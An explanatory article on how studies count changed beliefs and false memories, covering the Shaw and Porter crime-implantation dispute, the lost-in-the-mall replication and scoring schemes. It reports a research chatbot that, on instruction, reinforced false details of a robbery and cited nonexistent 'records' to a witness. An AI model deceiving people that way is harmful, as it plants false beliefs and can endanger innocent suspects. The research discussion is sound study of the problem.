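# Measuring whether AI changes what people believe and remember

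## What counts as a changed belief or a changed memory

Psychologists have studied for decades how other people's words alter what someone believes or remembers. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and J. C. Palmer showed people film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates changed with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "bumped". The subject matters to courts, which rely on witnesses, and it became a public controversy in the 1990s, when psychotherapy clients began to report childhood abuse that they had not remembered before. Researchers now study whether chatbots built on large language models have similar effects, and they report how many people a chatbot misled or how far it shifted their opinions. What these figures mean depends on what the researchers counted as a changed belief or memory.

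In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Some viewers then talked to a chatbot, introduced as a police chatbot, which asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car". The question wrongly assumed there was a car, since the robbers had come on foot. When a viewer said yes, the chatbot confirmed the answer and added that the camera had probably caught the vehicle. Later the viewers were asked, "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", and answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes". The researchers counted every answer above the midpoint as a false memory.

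Suppose a viewer marks 6, a fairly firm yes. She may not remember a car and may simply be giving the answer that seems wanted, which psychologists call compliance. (Demand characteristics are the cues from which participants can infer what the researchers expect.) She may be guessing, because she did not notice how the robbers arrived and robbers often have a car. Or she may trust the chatbot, which wrote as if it had the case file. One viewer typed that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have". There were no records and no tattoo, but on the later test that viewer reported having seen a tattoo.

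The viewer who marks 6 may also have a car in mind but be wrong about where it came from. Judging the origin of a remembered detail, such as whether it came from the video or the conversation afterwards, is called source monitoring, and people do it quickly and imperfectly. Finally, she may have the full experience of remembering, in which she pictures a car pulling up.

Chan and colleagues define false memories as recollections of events that did not occur or that differ from what happened. Their scale cannot distinguish a 6 that reflects such a recollection from one with another cause, such as compliance or trust in the records. The cause may hardly matter to a detective reading the transcript, since a confident yes misleads him either way. It matters more for whether the witness later corrects her answer. A witness who was only complying may do so once the pressure lifts, and one who trusted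 the records has a reason to do so when she learns that they never existed, but one who can picture the car may go on picturing it.

### Believing and remembering

Memory researchers divide ordinary remembering into two components. In *The role of belief in occurrence within autobiographical memory*, Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues use "recollection" for the mental re-experiencing of an event and "belief in occurrence" for the judgement that the event happened, whether or not anything comes to mind. For example, someone may be sure they ate breakfast this morning because they eat it every day, yet have no mental image of the meal.

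People can also keep a memory after they stop believing it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid childhood memory of an attempted kidnapping. He later learned that the story was invented and stopped believing it, but the memory remained. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described something similar. He seemed to remember a wartime bomb falling near his home, but he had in fact learned about it from a relative's letter. Otgaar, Mazzoni and Scoboria, in *On the Existence and Implications of Nonbelieved Memories*, review the research that followed from such anecdotes. When Mazzoni, Harvey and Scoboria (2010) screened a large sample, about 20% reported at least one such memory.

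That figure agrees quite well with an earlier one, although the two use different units. In *Plausibility and belief in autobiographical memory*, Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues (2004) asked 685 students about ten possible childhood events. In over 95% of cases, the answers followed a strict order, in which anyone who remembered an event also believed in it, and anyone who believed in it also found it plausible. The 95% is a share of cases, while the 20% is a share of people who have at least one exception somewhere in their lives. Otgaar and colleagues report that when researchers cued people to recall events without asking for disbelieved ones, 3.0% to 6.4% of the events they recalled were ones they no longer believed in.

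A person has a false belief if they accept that something happened or is true when it is not, whether or not they seem to remember it. A false memory adds the experience of remembering. *Unringing the bell*, a study of how to undo the effects of false-memory experiments on participants, reports that most schemes for classifying memory reports require both the belief and the experience of remembering before they count a false memory.

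The distinction matters because belief and recollection do not always rise and fall together. In the two studies by Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues, perceptual detail, emotion and the sense of reliving an event predicted how strongly people recollected it, but not how firmly they believed in it. Plausibility strongly predicted belief but only weakly predicted recollection. Social pressure can also raise belief quickly while hardly changing recollection ratings, as when people hear that a relative vouched for an event or that an expert has evidence of it. To produce false recollections, experimenters have generally had to make people search their memories repeatedly and visualise the scene. A short conversation with a confident chatbot is more like hearing a relative vouch for an event than like a week of guided imagery, so a changed belief is the likelier result unless the test can show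 that recollection changed too.

Correction can also change what people believe without changing what they remember. In one experiment that Otgaar and colleagues describe, adults and ten-year-olds came to report a childhood balloon ride that never took place. The researchers then told them that the ride was made up. Of those who had formed a false memory, 40% stopped believing the ride had happened but still remembered it.

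This two-part account also connects memory research to the study of persuasion, where the outcome is usually an opinion. In *On the persuadability of memory*, Nash, Wheeler and Hope ask whether changing people's memories is any more than changing their minds. They point out that attitudes and memories both shift more when the source is credible and when the attempt is repeated, and that warning people beforehand typically protects both better than warning them afterwards. They see belief as a possible link between the two fields. The fields had little to do with each other at the time (about 3% of 743 publications on memory distortion from 1998 to 2012 used the word "persuasion"), but studies of chatbots now borrow from both.

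### Three counts from one accusation

An experiment on false confessions shows that compliance, belief and something like memory can occur at very different rates when researchers count each separately. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a typing task on a computer and warned them not to touch the ALT key. After a minute the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter accused the student of having pressed the key. None of the students had pressed it, and they all denied it at first. The researchers varied the pace of the task and whether a second person, secretly working with them, claimed to have seen the student hit the key.

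They took three measurements. The experimenter asked the student to sign a confession, and a signature counted as compliance. Outside the room a stranger, also part of the team, asked what had happened; a student who accepted the blame in that conversation, with no experimenter to please, counted as having internalised the guilt. A student who supplied details of how it had happened counted as confabulating. Overall 69% signed, 28% internalised the guilt and 9% confabulated. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003), in *Individual differences and false confessions*, give the first two rates for each version of the experiment:

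| Version | Signed | Internalised |
|---|---|---|
| Slow task, no witness | 35% | 0% |
| Fast task, no witness | 65% | 12% |
| Slow task, false witness | 89% | 44% |
| Fast task, false witness | 100% | 65% |

In the top row, 35% of the students signed the statement, but the second, better measure found none who believed it. A study that treated signatures as evidence of belief would have reported that 35% believed it.

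Horselenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 34 women. The experimenter herself claimed to have seen the student press the forbidden key, and signing cost the student 80% of her fee. They report that 82% signed, 42% internalised the guilt and 58% confabulated (the percentages fit a total of 33 women). They describe their rates as somewhat higher than the original ones. That comparison is misleading for signing and internalising, because all of their students faced false evidence and many of the original students did not. Their rates for signing and internalising are slightly low compared with the two witness rows of the table.

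The confabulation rate, however, jumped to 58% in the replication. In the original experiment, the rate among students who faced a witness was at most about a fifth, assuming that the four groups were about equal in size and that every confabulator had faced a witness. The most likely reason for the jump, which Horselenberg and colleagues themselves point to, is a small change in wording that altered what was measured. The original experimenters asked students to try to recollect how the crash had happened, and the replication asked what *could* have happened. A person can answer the second question without believing the answer, which also explains how more students confabulated than internalised.

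### The two laboratory procedures

Most of the experimental evidence on false memory comes from two procedures. One is implantation, in which researchers try to make someone remember a whole event that never happened. *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) describes how these studies usually run. Researchers tell participants that the study is about how people recall childhood, then present several events that the participant's family supposedly supplied. One is invented, such as a balloon ride or spilling a bowl of punch over the bride's parents at a wedding, and a relative has usually confirmed that, to their knowledge, it never happened. Participants typically do not remember it at first. Over two or three interviews, generally within a week, the interviewer encourages them to try, often with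 guided visualisation. Judges then read the transcripts and use written criteria to decide who has formed a false memory.

Those criteria have differed between laboratories. Some researchers accepted a statement that the participant remembered the event. Others required details beyond those suggested, or a rating above some threshold. In published studies of healthy young adults, false memory rates have ranged from 0% to 65%, partly because of the criteria and partly because the events and interviewers differed. The mega-analysis applied a single coding scheme to 423 transcripts from eight studies and classed 30.4% as false memories. A further 23% showed some acceptance of the event without enough signs of remembering it. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, who drew up the scheme, did not treat the words "I remember" as sufficient evidence of a memory. They compared them to the words "I confess",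 which do not establish that a person believes in their own guilt.

The misinformation procedure tests memory for details of an event. People witness the event, usually on film, then receive false information about it in a question or a written account, and then take a memory test. The test questions about the falsified details are called critical items. In a standard example, the film shows a knife and the later account mentions a gun. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) say in *Trained but still tricked* that around 30% of participants typically report the false detail. The robbery experiment uses a version of this procedure in which a chatbot replaces the written account.

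In a misinformation experiment, the researchers have the film, so they know what happened, and they can give the same critical items to people who were not misled. But the responses are usually thin, often just a mark on a form. An implantation study produces pages of talk that a judge can examine for imagery, doubt and elaboration, but the researchers rely on a relative's memory to know whether the event happened, and relatives can forget. Bücken and colleagues used a newer version that doesn't involve a relative. Participants first report which childhood events happened to them, and a week later the researchers present one of the rejected events as one the participant had confirmed.

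### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

A chatbot that changes a person's belief has not necessarily done anything wrong, since people often change their beliefs for good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats persuasion as a broad category that covers any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

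In the robbery experiment, the chatbot cited records that did not exist, which is misrepresentation under any interpretation, and the researchers had instructed the model to reinforce the false details. A chatbot that repeated a false detail by mistake would be harder to classify. The witness might end up with the same belief about the car, but by this definition nobody would have deceived her.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, which fails to respect their autonomy whether or not it works. Outcome harm requires that the attempt succeed and that the new belief or action be bad for the person. Assessing process harm means examining what the model does and how often (its propensity), while assessing outcome harm means examining what happens to people (the model's efficacy). A before-and-after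 difference in belief is evidence only of efficacy, and it doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes they record may result partly from honest argument.

Their account of outcome harm also fits the robbery poorly. It is based on the interests of the person manipulated, but a witness who wrongly remembers a car may not be harmed by the mistake, which instead puts anyone who owns a similar car at risk.

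Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues quote it, prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when these practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Experimenters cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, so they measure milder effects. A laboratory result may therefore show that a technique changes minds but leave open whether the prohibition would apply to it.

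### Four choices behind every rate

Anyone who reports the percentage of beliefs or memories that an influence changed has first made four decisions, and readers can seldom tell from the percentage what those decisions were.

The definition of the outcome usually affects a study's result more than any other choice. In the study by Bücken and colleagues, 294 people were told that they had earlier confirmed a childhood event which they had in fact denied. When they rated the event in that same session, 3.4% reported a false memory of it, and another 15% reported a false belief that it had happened, without a memory of it. The paper gives both figures and their sum. Counting both groups as having false memories would give a rate of 18.4%, more than five times the rate under the stricter definition.

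The number of changed beliefs or memories a study reports depends on its scoring rule. In *Trying to recollect past events*, Smeets, Merckelbach and colleagues (2005) criticize studies in which people rate how likely it is that a childhood event happened to them, imagine the event, and then rate it again. If a rating rises from 1 to 3 on an eight-point scale from "definitely did not happen" to "definitely did happen", the person has become less sure but still thinks the event probably did not happen. That change is real and may be important, but Smeets and colleagues would call it a belief only if the rating passed the midpoint, and even then they would not call it a memory. The robbery experiment counted any answer above the midpoint as a false memory, so a hesitant 5 and an emphatic 7 counted equally.

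A baseline is the rate in a comparison group that did not receive the influence under study, so the choice of baseline determines which influence is measured. The rate among viewers questioned by the generative chatbot was 36.4%, about 26 percentage points higher than among viewers who were asked no misleading questions and about 15 points higher than among viewers who were asked the same questions on a printed-style form. The larger gap measures the whole effect of the misleading interview. The smaller gap is closer to what the chatbot added, so it is the relevant one for judging whether AI worsens the effect of misleading questions.

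The last question is whether a percentage counts responses or people. Chan and colleagues describe the 36.4% as a share of users' responses in their abstract but as a share of users in their results. Only the first description fits the arithmetic, because viewers gave an average of 1.82 false answers to five critical questions, and 1.82 divided by five is 36.4%. The average would be the same whether nearly everyone accepted one or two false details or some people accepted four and others none, so it doesn't show how many viewers accepted at least one.

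## Interviews scored by judges: the dispute over false memories of crime

In an implantation study, two trained judges usually read the transcript of the last interview separately and use the coding scheme to sort it into a category such as "false memory", "images but no memory" or "no memory". When the judges disagree, they discuss the case or choose the stricter category.

Saying "I remember" is an imperfect sign of a false memory, partly because people differ in how they talk about the past. In their mega-analysis of 423 transcripts, Scoboria and colleagues compared such statements with other signs of remembering. Of the 93 reports they placed in the two strongest categories of false memory, eight contained no explicit claim to remember. In two of those eight, the participant had slipped into the present tense ("I bump into the table with my shoulder"), as people sometimes do when they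 relive a scene. Another eight participants did claim to remember, but the rest of what they said suggested that they had only accepted that the event happened. Four of these eight both claimed a memory and denied having one. About a tenth of all participants described the event vividly and then said that they had no memory of it.

A judge therefore has to weigh the whole report, and the result depends on what the scheme tells the judge to weigh.

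### An invented crime

In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to convince students that they had broken the law as young teenagers. They sent questionnaires to the caregivers of 126 students at a Canadian university. They kept only students who, according to the caregiver, had been through at least one highly emotional event in early adolescence but had never had contact with the police. Sixty took part, for $50 each. The researchers told half of them that between the ages of 11 and 14 they had committed an assault, an assault with a weapon or a theft, and that the police had become involved. They told the other half that they had been injured, been attacked by a dog or lost a large sum of money.

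Shaw interviewed every student three times, about a week apart, for about 40 minutes each time. She began with the true event, which made her seem well informed. Then she described the false one, naming the student's home city and a real friend who had supposedly been there. None of the students recalled it at first. She told them, falsely, that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough, took them through a guided imagery exercise and asked them to spend time every night at home picturing the event. When they spoke she nodded, asked "what else?" and left long silences, which they often filled with more details. If they asked whether a detail was right, she might reply that it sounded like what their parents had described.

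Shaw and Porter counted a false memory only when a student met six criteria:

1. In the last interview, the student indicated remembering the event by reporting details of it.
2. The account included key false information from the interviewer, at least the location and the friend's presence.
3. When asked to tell the story from start to finish, the student gave a basic account that went beyond what the interviewer had supplied and contained at least ten details.
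4. The student had not recalled the event as soon as the interviewer raised it.
5. The student reported not having discussed the questionnaire with a parent or caregiver.
6. After learning that the event was invented, the student said yes when asked about having believed "that you had forgotten the event and that it actually happened".

In the crime group, 21 of 30 students (70%) met all six criteria, as did 23 of 30 in the other group. Shaw and Porter called their definition very conservative. They had planned to use the older division between partial and complete false memories, but the students gave so much detail that Shaw and Porter thought hardly anyone would have counted as partial.

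Some of their data fit the word "rich" poorly. On scales from 1 to 7, the 21 students rated their confidence in the false memory at 2.86 on average and its vividness at 2.68, compared with 5.30 and 4.73 for the true event. These are the figures as first published, and the journal later corrected some of the paper's statistics. Eight of the 21 gave no details of the contact with the police.

### The same interviews under three schemes

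Shaw and Porter shared their transcripts with critics who doubted the result. In *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017) had two trained judges reclassify the reports using the original scheme and two others. The judges did not know the original study or what the critics expected to find.

One was a scheme that the psychologist Stephen Lindsay and colleagues published in 2004. Its only test for a false memory is whether the participant appeared to believe they were remembering the event. If the participant described images of the event without seeming to experience them as memories, the judge puts the report in a separate category. The other was a scheme that Scoboria and colleagues built for their pooled transcripts. It combines ratings of how far the participant accepted the event, how much imagery the report contained and how much the participant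 added to the suggestion.

The counts for the 30 students in the crime group were as follows.

| Category | Original scheme | Lindsay scheme | Scoboria scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | 21 (70%) | 9 (30%) | 8 (27%) |
| Acceptance, or images without memory | 3 (10%) | 13 (43%) | 13 (43%) |
| Detailed account, but student denied having believed it | 4 (13%) | – | – |
| Vivid account, but student denied remembering it | – | – | 3 (10%) |
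| No memory | 2 (7%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |

Wade and colleagues give the Scoboria figure as 26% because they added two percentages that they had already rounded. The Lindsay and Scoboria schemes differ by only one student. Adding the second row to the first gives totals of 22 and 21 students, almost the same as the original 21. Wade and colleagues concluded that the 70% was a mixture of students who seemed to remember the crime and students who had accepted the suggestion, speculated about it or formed mental images.

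The scheme with six criteria counts more than twice as many false memories as the scheme with one, because adding a criterion makes a definition stricter only against the error that the criterion screens out. Only the first of the six mentions remembering, and it treats the reporting of details as evidence of it. The second and third concern what the student said and how much, the fourth and fifth guard against real events and outside help, and the sixth concerns belief. A student could believe what her parents had supposedly written, picture the scene as instructed, describe the picture and meet all six criteria without feeling that she remembered anything.

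*Psychologists clash over how easy it is to implant false memories* (Oxenham, 2018) includes an example of this kind from Wade. A participant guesses that a classmate was wearing a red T-shirt, because he often did, and that the event must have happened on her street, near her house. She then says that she can imagine the event but doesn't remember it. Wade reckoned that the guess alone would provide six of the ten details required. The threshold was also low for interviews designed to draw out detail, since the students who qualified gave around 70 details on average.

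The debriefing question has a similar weakness, because someone with no memory of an event can truthfully say that she believed she had forgotten it. A student may also have felt pressure to say yes, since saying no after three weeks of describing an assault would have meant admitting that she had made it up. Shaw and Porter acknowledged that they could not rule out dishonest answers, but thought them unlikely. They reported that students whom Shaw met months later were still astonished at having been fooled.

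Wade and colleagues could not check two of the criteria when they recoded the interviews. Nobody had recorded the debriefings, so they took the answers about belief from Shaw and Porter's spreadsheet and assumed that no student had talked to a parent. Their 70% therefore confirms only the scoring of the transcripts.

Their judges agreed on 80% of reports, a figure not corrected for chance agreement, and they settled 79% of the disputed cases in the stricter category. When Wade and colleagues instead settled every dispute in the more lenient category, the Scoboria rate rose to 33% and the Lindsay rate to 43%. Both rates are still far below 70%, but the change added four of the 30 students to the Lindsay count.

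The two replacement schemes also agree less well outside the crime group. Among the 30 students who heard about an injury, a dog attack or lost money, the Lindsay scheme yields six false memories (20%) and the Scoboria scheme 11 (37%). Four of the 11 were "partial" memories, and without them the rates are close again. The schemes are also not independent of the critics, since Wade helped write both and Garry helped write Lindsay's. Their agreement on the crime group is therefore weaker support than if three unconnected laboratories had devised the three schemes.

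### Readers without a scheme

Wade and colleagues acknowledged that two scoring schemes can agree and both be wrong, so they asked people to judge transcripts without using a scheme. They recruited 102 online workers for one experiment and 214 for another, explained Shaw and Porter's procedure, and gave them transcripts that Shaw and Porter had all classed as false memories. The readers rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the participant had experienced remembering the event.

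In the first experiment, the mean was about 66 for reports that the Lindsay scheme also classed as memories and 17 for those it reclassified as images without memory. One report that it reclassified as no memory had a mean of 6. In the second experiment, the means were 52 for the agreed memories and 22 for the images.

These ratings are good evidence about what the term "false memory" conveys. Someone who reads in a newspaper that 70% of students formed false memories of a crime will imagine reports like those that scored 66, but many of the 21 students gave no such report. The ratings are weaker evidence about what the students experienced, because the readers read the same words as the judges and may have relied on the same phrases. In the second experiment, the readers' ratings were barely past the midpoint even for the agreed cases.

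Shaw objected, as Oxenham reports, that there is no reason to expect laypeople to identify or define false memories well. In her later paper *Do False Memories Look Real?* (2020), 124 students in Canada and 82 participants in Britain watched two videos of the same person from the original experiment, one describing a true event and one a false event, and judged after each whether the event had really happened. They were right about 57% of the false accounts in Canada and 44% in Britain, and neither figure was distinguishable from guessing.

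That result does not undermine the earlier test with lay readers. The observers judged whether an event had happened, whereas the readers judged whether a person seemed to be remembering. Someone who sincerely experiences a false memory should look much like a person recalling a real event. The videos also came from only eight people. Shaw and Porter had classed all eight as having false memories, as had Wade's judges, so the videos included none of the disputed reports.

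### Shaw's reply and the correction

Shaw answered the critique in the same journal in 2018. She argued first that she and Porter had wanted to learn about false confessions. Researchers in that field use a single category, the internalised false confession, for suspects who come to believe they are guilty, whether or not they seem to remember the crime. A suspect who believes she did it may confess and go to prison even if she has no memory of it. Shaw pointed out that under all three schemes, a large share of the students came to believe in a crime that never happened. Oxenham, who had covered the original study enthusiastically, agreed with her on this point and thought the recoding had strengthened the study's finding about false belief.

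She also doubted that outsiders can separate belief from memory, because memories are partly beliefs about what happened and people build beliefs out of memories. Only participants know whether they are having the experience of remembering, so their own reports should count, and the original scheme at least included a question to them. In most implantation studies judges decide, and the published papers give little detail about how those judges were trained. Shaw had asked the researchers who ran the original lost-in-the-mall experiment of 1995 how they had coded their data, but they could not remember.

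Her remedy was to have people count observable features of a report, such as details, and rely less on overall impressions. In the crime study, two coders counted details with very high agreement (0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect). That shows they counted consistently, but not that details indicate memory. If people who are guessing also produce plenty of details, two careful coders will both mistake guesses for memories.

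The argument that the student is the best judge of whether she remembered is stronger, but it also counts against the original scheme, because the obvious step is then to ask her, and the debriefing question was about belief instead. Shaw and Porter had written in 2015 that future studies should have participants say whether they remember an event or only know or believe that it happened. In her reply, Shaw conceded that it would have been useful to code beliefs and memories separately alongside the new scheme, and she recommended that researchers on internalised confessions do so.

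Her point about confessions still holds despite the critique, as long as the result is described as one about belief. About 70% of the students accepted, at least to some extent, that they had committed a crime. Between 27% and 43% seemed to remember committing it, depending on the scoring scheme and how the judges settled their disagreements.

Apart from the scoring dispute, Nick Brown and James Heathers, who look for statistical errors in psychology papers, found several in the 2015 article. According to BuzzFeed News' *Scientists Are Doubting A Famous Study*, one of the largest concerned the average number of details in the false memories, which was about 65, not 72. Shaw said the mistakes came from spreadsheet cells missed in calculations. *Psychological Science* corrected the article in a *Corrigendum* (2018) that April. Lindsay, by then the journal's editor as well as an author of both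 replacement schemes, told BuzzFeed News that no error changed the findings "in a qualitative way", but that their number did not reflect well on the authors or the journal. The errors did not affect the 70% figure, which critics had challenged only because of the scoring.

### One scheme for 423 transcripts

Wade and colleagues had become suspicious of the 70% because it was so far from the usual result of implantation studies. That usual result had been difficult to work out. The standard method, meta-analysis, combines the summary figures of many studies, but the studies must have measured the outcome similarly enough for their results to be put on a common scale. Implantation studies had not, and nobody knew how much their standards differed, so Scoboria and colleagues rescored the transcripts themselves.

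Scoboria and colleagues had raters look for seven features: statements of remembering, acceptance of the suggestion, elaboration beyond it, mental imagery, a coherent story, emotion, and no final denial of remembering the event. A different pair of raters scored each feature, which partly meets Shaw's request because no single rater judged the whole report. The researchers based the final categories on acceptance, elaboration, imagery and the absence of a denial, and kept the other three features as a check.

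| Category | Rule | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and elaboration | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, imagery and elaboration | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with some imagery and elaboration | 8.5% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance, but too little else to count as a memory | 23.0% |
| Rejected | Would otherwise count as a memory, but the participant denied having one | 10.4% |
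| No memory | No acceptance | 36.2% |

The first three rows add up to the overall rate of 30.4%. The first two add up to 22%, which Wade and colleagues compared with the 70%. The 22% figure has since become a standard reference point. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a review for expert witnesses by Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), describes the 70% as an outlier against an average of 22%. A lawyer could quote 22% or 30% from the same data, depending on whether partial memories count.

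The participants' own ratings support the lower figure as an estimate of how many people felt they were remembering. Many had rated how far they remembered the event, rather than just knew about it, and how far they relived it. Both ratings were clearly higher in the full and robust groups, while the partial group was closer to those who had merely accepted the event. Only 36% of the partial group said they remembered it, against 91% of the full and robust groups. The ratings also partly address Shaw's doubt about outside judges, because the categories that raters built from transcripts broadly match the participants' own reports.

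In two of the studies, with 116 participants in total, people rated on an eight-point scale how firmly they believed the event had occurred. The average was 4.71, and it did not differ reliably between the categories, even between people with robust false memories and people with none. A question about belief, like the one in Shaw and Porter's debriefing, would therefore have been little help in identifying the false memories in those samples. The result is also a problem for the Scoboria scheme, because the raters' judgement of "acceptance" was supposed to indicate belief indirectly.

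The pooled rate hides large differences between procedures. When the suggestion included personal details, such as a real teacher's name, 39.6% of participants formed false memories, compared with 24.0% when it did not. The rate was 37.3% with instructions to imagine the event and 19.0% without them. It was slightly lower when studies used doctored photographs of the event, perhaps because a photograph leaves people less to imagine. In studies that used personal details and imagination but no doctored photograph, 46.1% of participants formed false memories. Researchers had not randomly assigned people to these combinations, and the studies differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much each technique contributed.

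Shaw and Porter used this combination, so the 46.1% is a fairer comparison than the 22%. The recoded rate of 27% to 30% looks low next to 46.1%, though with only 30 students the uncertainty around 30% runs from roughly 17% to 48%. Shaw and Porter's original figure of 70% also looks less strange. Under the same three conditions, Scoboria and colleagues judged that 69.7% of participants had at least accepted the event, so 70% is about what earlier studies would predict for belief and memory combined.

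The pooled estimate leaves out four other published studies, with 221 participants, because their transcripts no longer existed. Those studies had reported false memories in 20% to 56% of participants, with a weighted average of 39.5%. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether they used more suggestive methods or more generous scoring.

### Keeping what a second team would need

Critics could check the 70% figure because Shaw and Porter had kept and shared their transcripts, but they could not check the debriefing answers, which existed only as spreadsheet entries. More recently, researchers have re-examined the count of false memories in a replication of the lost-in-the-mall experiment, again because the data had been released.

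Studies of chatbots have an advantage here because the software can save every word of the conversation. But a second team also needs a record of how the conversation affected people. In the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, that record was only a mark on a scale, which no second team could recode to separate memory from belief. To support a claim about false memories, a study of this kind would have to ask people to describe the event in their own words and say whether they remember each detail or only believe it. It would also have to publish those answers, with identifying details removed, alongside the conversations.

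New forms of influence may well call for new scoring rules, and Shaw and Porter had a reason for theirs. Researchers who introduce a new rule can also score the same answers with an established scheme and publish both counts. If the 2015 paper had reported both 70% and 30%, readers would have known from the start that most of the effect might be belief rather than memory. The same precaution applies when a language model does the scoring. The model's exact instructions are then part of the coding scheme and should be published with the data.

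## One set of interviews counted several ways: the lost-in-the-mall replication

The best-known implantation study had only 24 participants. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published it in 1995 as *The Formation of False Memories*. Each participant read four short stories about their own childhood. Three came from an older relative, and the researchers had invented the other, in which the participant, aged about five, got lost in a shopping mall and cried until an elderly woman helped. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each story and then talked about it in two interviews. Loftus and Pickrell judged that six of the 24 (25%) had come to remember getting lost in the mall, fully or partly.

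They called this an "existence proof" and said they could not estimate how many people might be misled in this way. With so few participants, a result of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 45%. They did not explain how they distinguished full memories from partial ones or say how many of each they found. The study nevertheless entered most introductory psychology textbooks, and expert witnesses have cited it in court, including at the trial of the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

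### The Irish replication

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with five times as many people. They preregistered it, publishing their design and planned analyses before collecting the data, and said in advance that they would count any rate between 15% and 35% as a successful replication.

A relative of each participant described real events from the participant's childhood and a typical family shopping trip. The relative also said whether the participant had ever got lost in a shopping centre or department store, and how sure they were. The researchers excluded 63 people whose relatives thought this might have happened, which left 123. That was about a third of those who started, so getting lost in a shop is evidently common.

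The invented story used details from the family. One participant read about a trip with their mother to Dunnes Stores in Charleville, where they ran ahead to the sweets aisle, lost sight of her and started crying. One to two weeks after the written stage, a student researcher who did not know the participant interviewed them by video, and again after a similar gap. The interviewers asked open questions, encouraged people to keep thinking ("it might come back to you") and offered details from the story when someone was stuck.

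Two other members of the team coded each transcript. They coded a memory as full when the participant "substantially remembers the event", even if minor details were missing. They coded it as partial when the participant remembered some element, "however minor", but not when the participant only speculated. For example, a participant who remembered only that the elderly lady was nice and that seeing their mother again was a relief would be coded as having a partial memory.

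At the written stage, 18 people had a full or partial memory of the invented event. The number rose to 24 in the first interview and 43 in the second, when ten people (8%) had full memories and 33 (27%) had partial ones. Those 43 were 34.96% of the 123 participants, so one more case would have taken the rate above the preregistered limit. A slightly higher rate would hardly have refuted Loftus and Pickrell, so such a limit is only loosely tied to the claim under test.

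### What the participants and the jurors thought

At the end of the second interview, before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants directly whether they remembered each event. Only 17 of the 123 (14%) said they remembered getting lost. Another 64 (52%) said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. The remaining 42 reported neither.

The coders also counted more of the true events as remembered than the participants did (87% versus 75%). Some of the gap between 35% and 14% for the invented event may therefore come from a general difference in how researchers and other people use the word "remember". That difference can't explain all of it, because the gap is proportionally much wider for the invented event than for the true ones.

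People whom the coders classed as having a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average across the two interviews, compared with 6.1 for the true events. Their willingness to testify in court that the event had happened averaged 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the true events. When the interviewers revealed that one story was false and asked which, 85% of all participants picked the mall story. Murphy and colleagues point out that families often told many of the true stories, so some people may have identified the false one by elimination.

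The researchers also asked 1,006 people to act as jurors and read extracts from 111 of the second interviews. Each juror read about one true event and one false event from different participants. The jurors thought the speaker was remembering the false event in 39% of cases. For the same 111 participants, the coders' rate was 32% and the participants' own rate was 12%.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that false memories can convince observers. The jurors' answers support this only in part. They believed the event had happened in 70% of the cases coded as full memories, but also in 56% of the cases coded as no memory. Most of their belief therefore did not depend on the speaker having a false memory. The event was ordinary, and nobody had told the jurors that any of the stories might be untrue. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, object that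 real jurors hear cross-examination and a defence lawyer whose job is to challenge the evidence.

### The recount that ended at five people

Murphy and colleagues put their data and transcripts online. Andrews and Brewin, two psychologists who had long questioned implantation studies, used them in *Lost in the Mall?* (2024) to examine the 43 reports that the coders had classed as false memories. They divided the invented story into six core details: the child was about five, was lost for an extended time, cried, was in the suggested shop or shopping centre, got help from an elderly woman, and was reunited with the family. For each detail they recorded whether the participant recalled it explicitly, recalled it differently, was uncertain, did not recall it or never mentioned it.

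On average, the 43 participants explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six details. Those with full memories averaged 2.70, those with partial memories averaged 1.09, and nobody recalled more than four, according to the review by Drouin and colleagues. Thirteen people, all with partial memories, explicitly recalled none. Two of the ten people with full memories and 19 of the 33 with partial memories did not explicitly recall getting lost, the event they were supposed to remember.

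Andrews and Brewin also looked for experiences that might have been real, and found them in the accounts of 38 of the 123 participants, including 22 of the 43 with coded false memories. Some described getting lost somewhere else or more than once, and others described something similar, such as being left behind. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they quote a participant who did not really remember the suggested episode but said that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence". They say all these participants clearly distinguished their real experience from the suggested one.

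They then proposed that researchers exclude people who may have had a similar real experience, require a minimum number of core details, and consider whether participants say they remember the event. When they applied these three restrictions to the Irish data one after another, five people were left, or 4% of the original 123.

The same interviews therefore support all the following counts. The counts of 22 and 21 come from applying a single restriction to the 43 coded memories.

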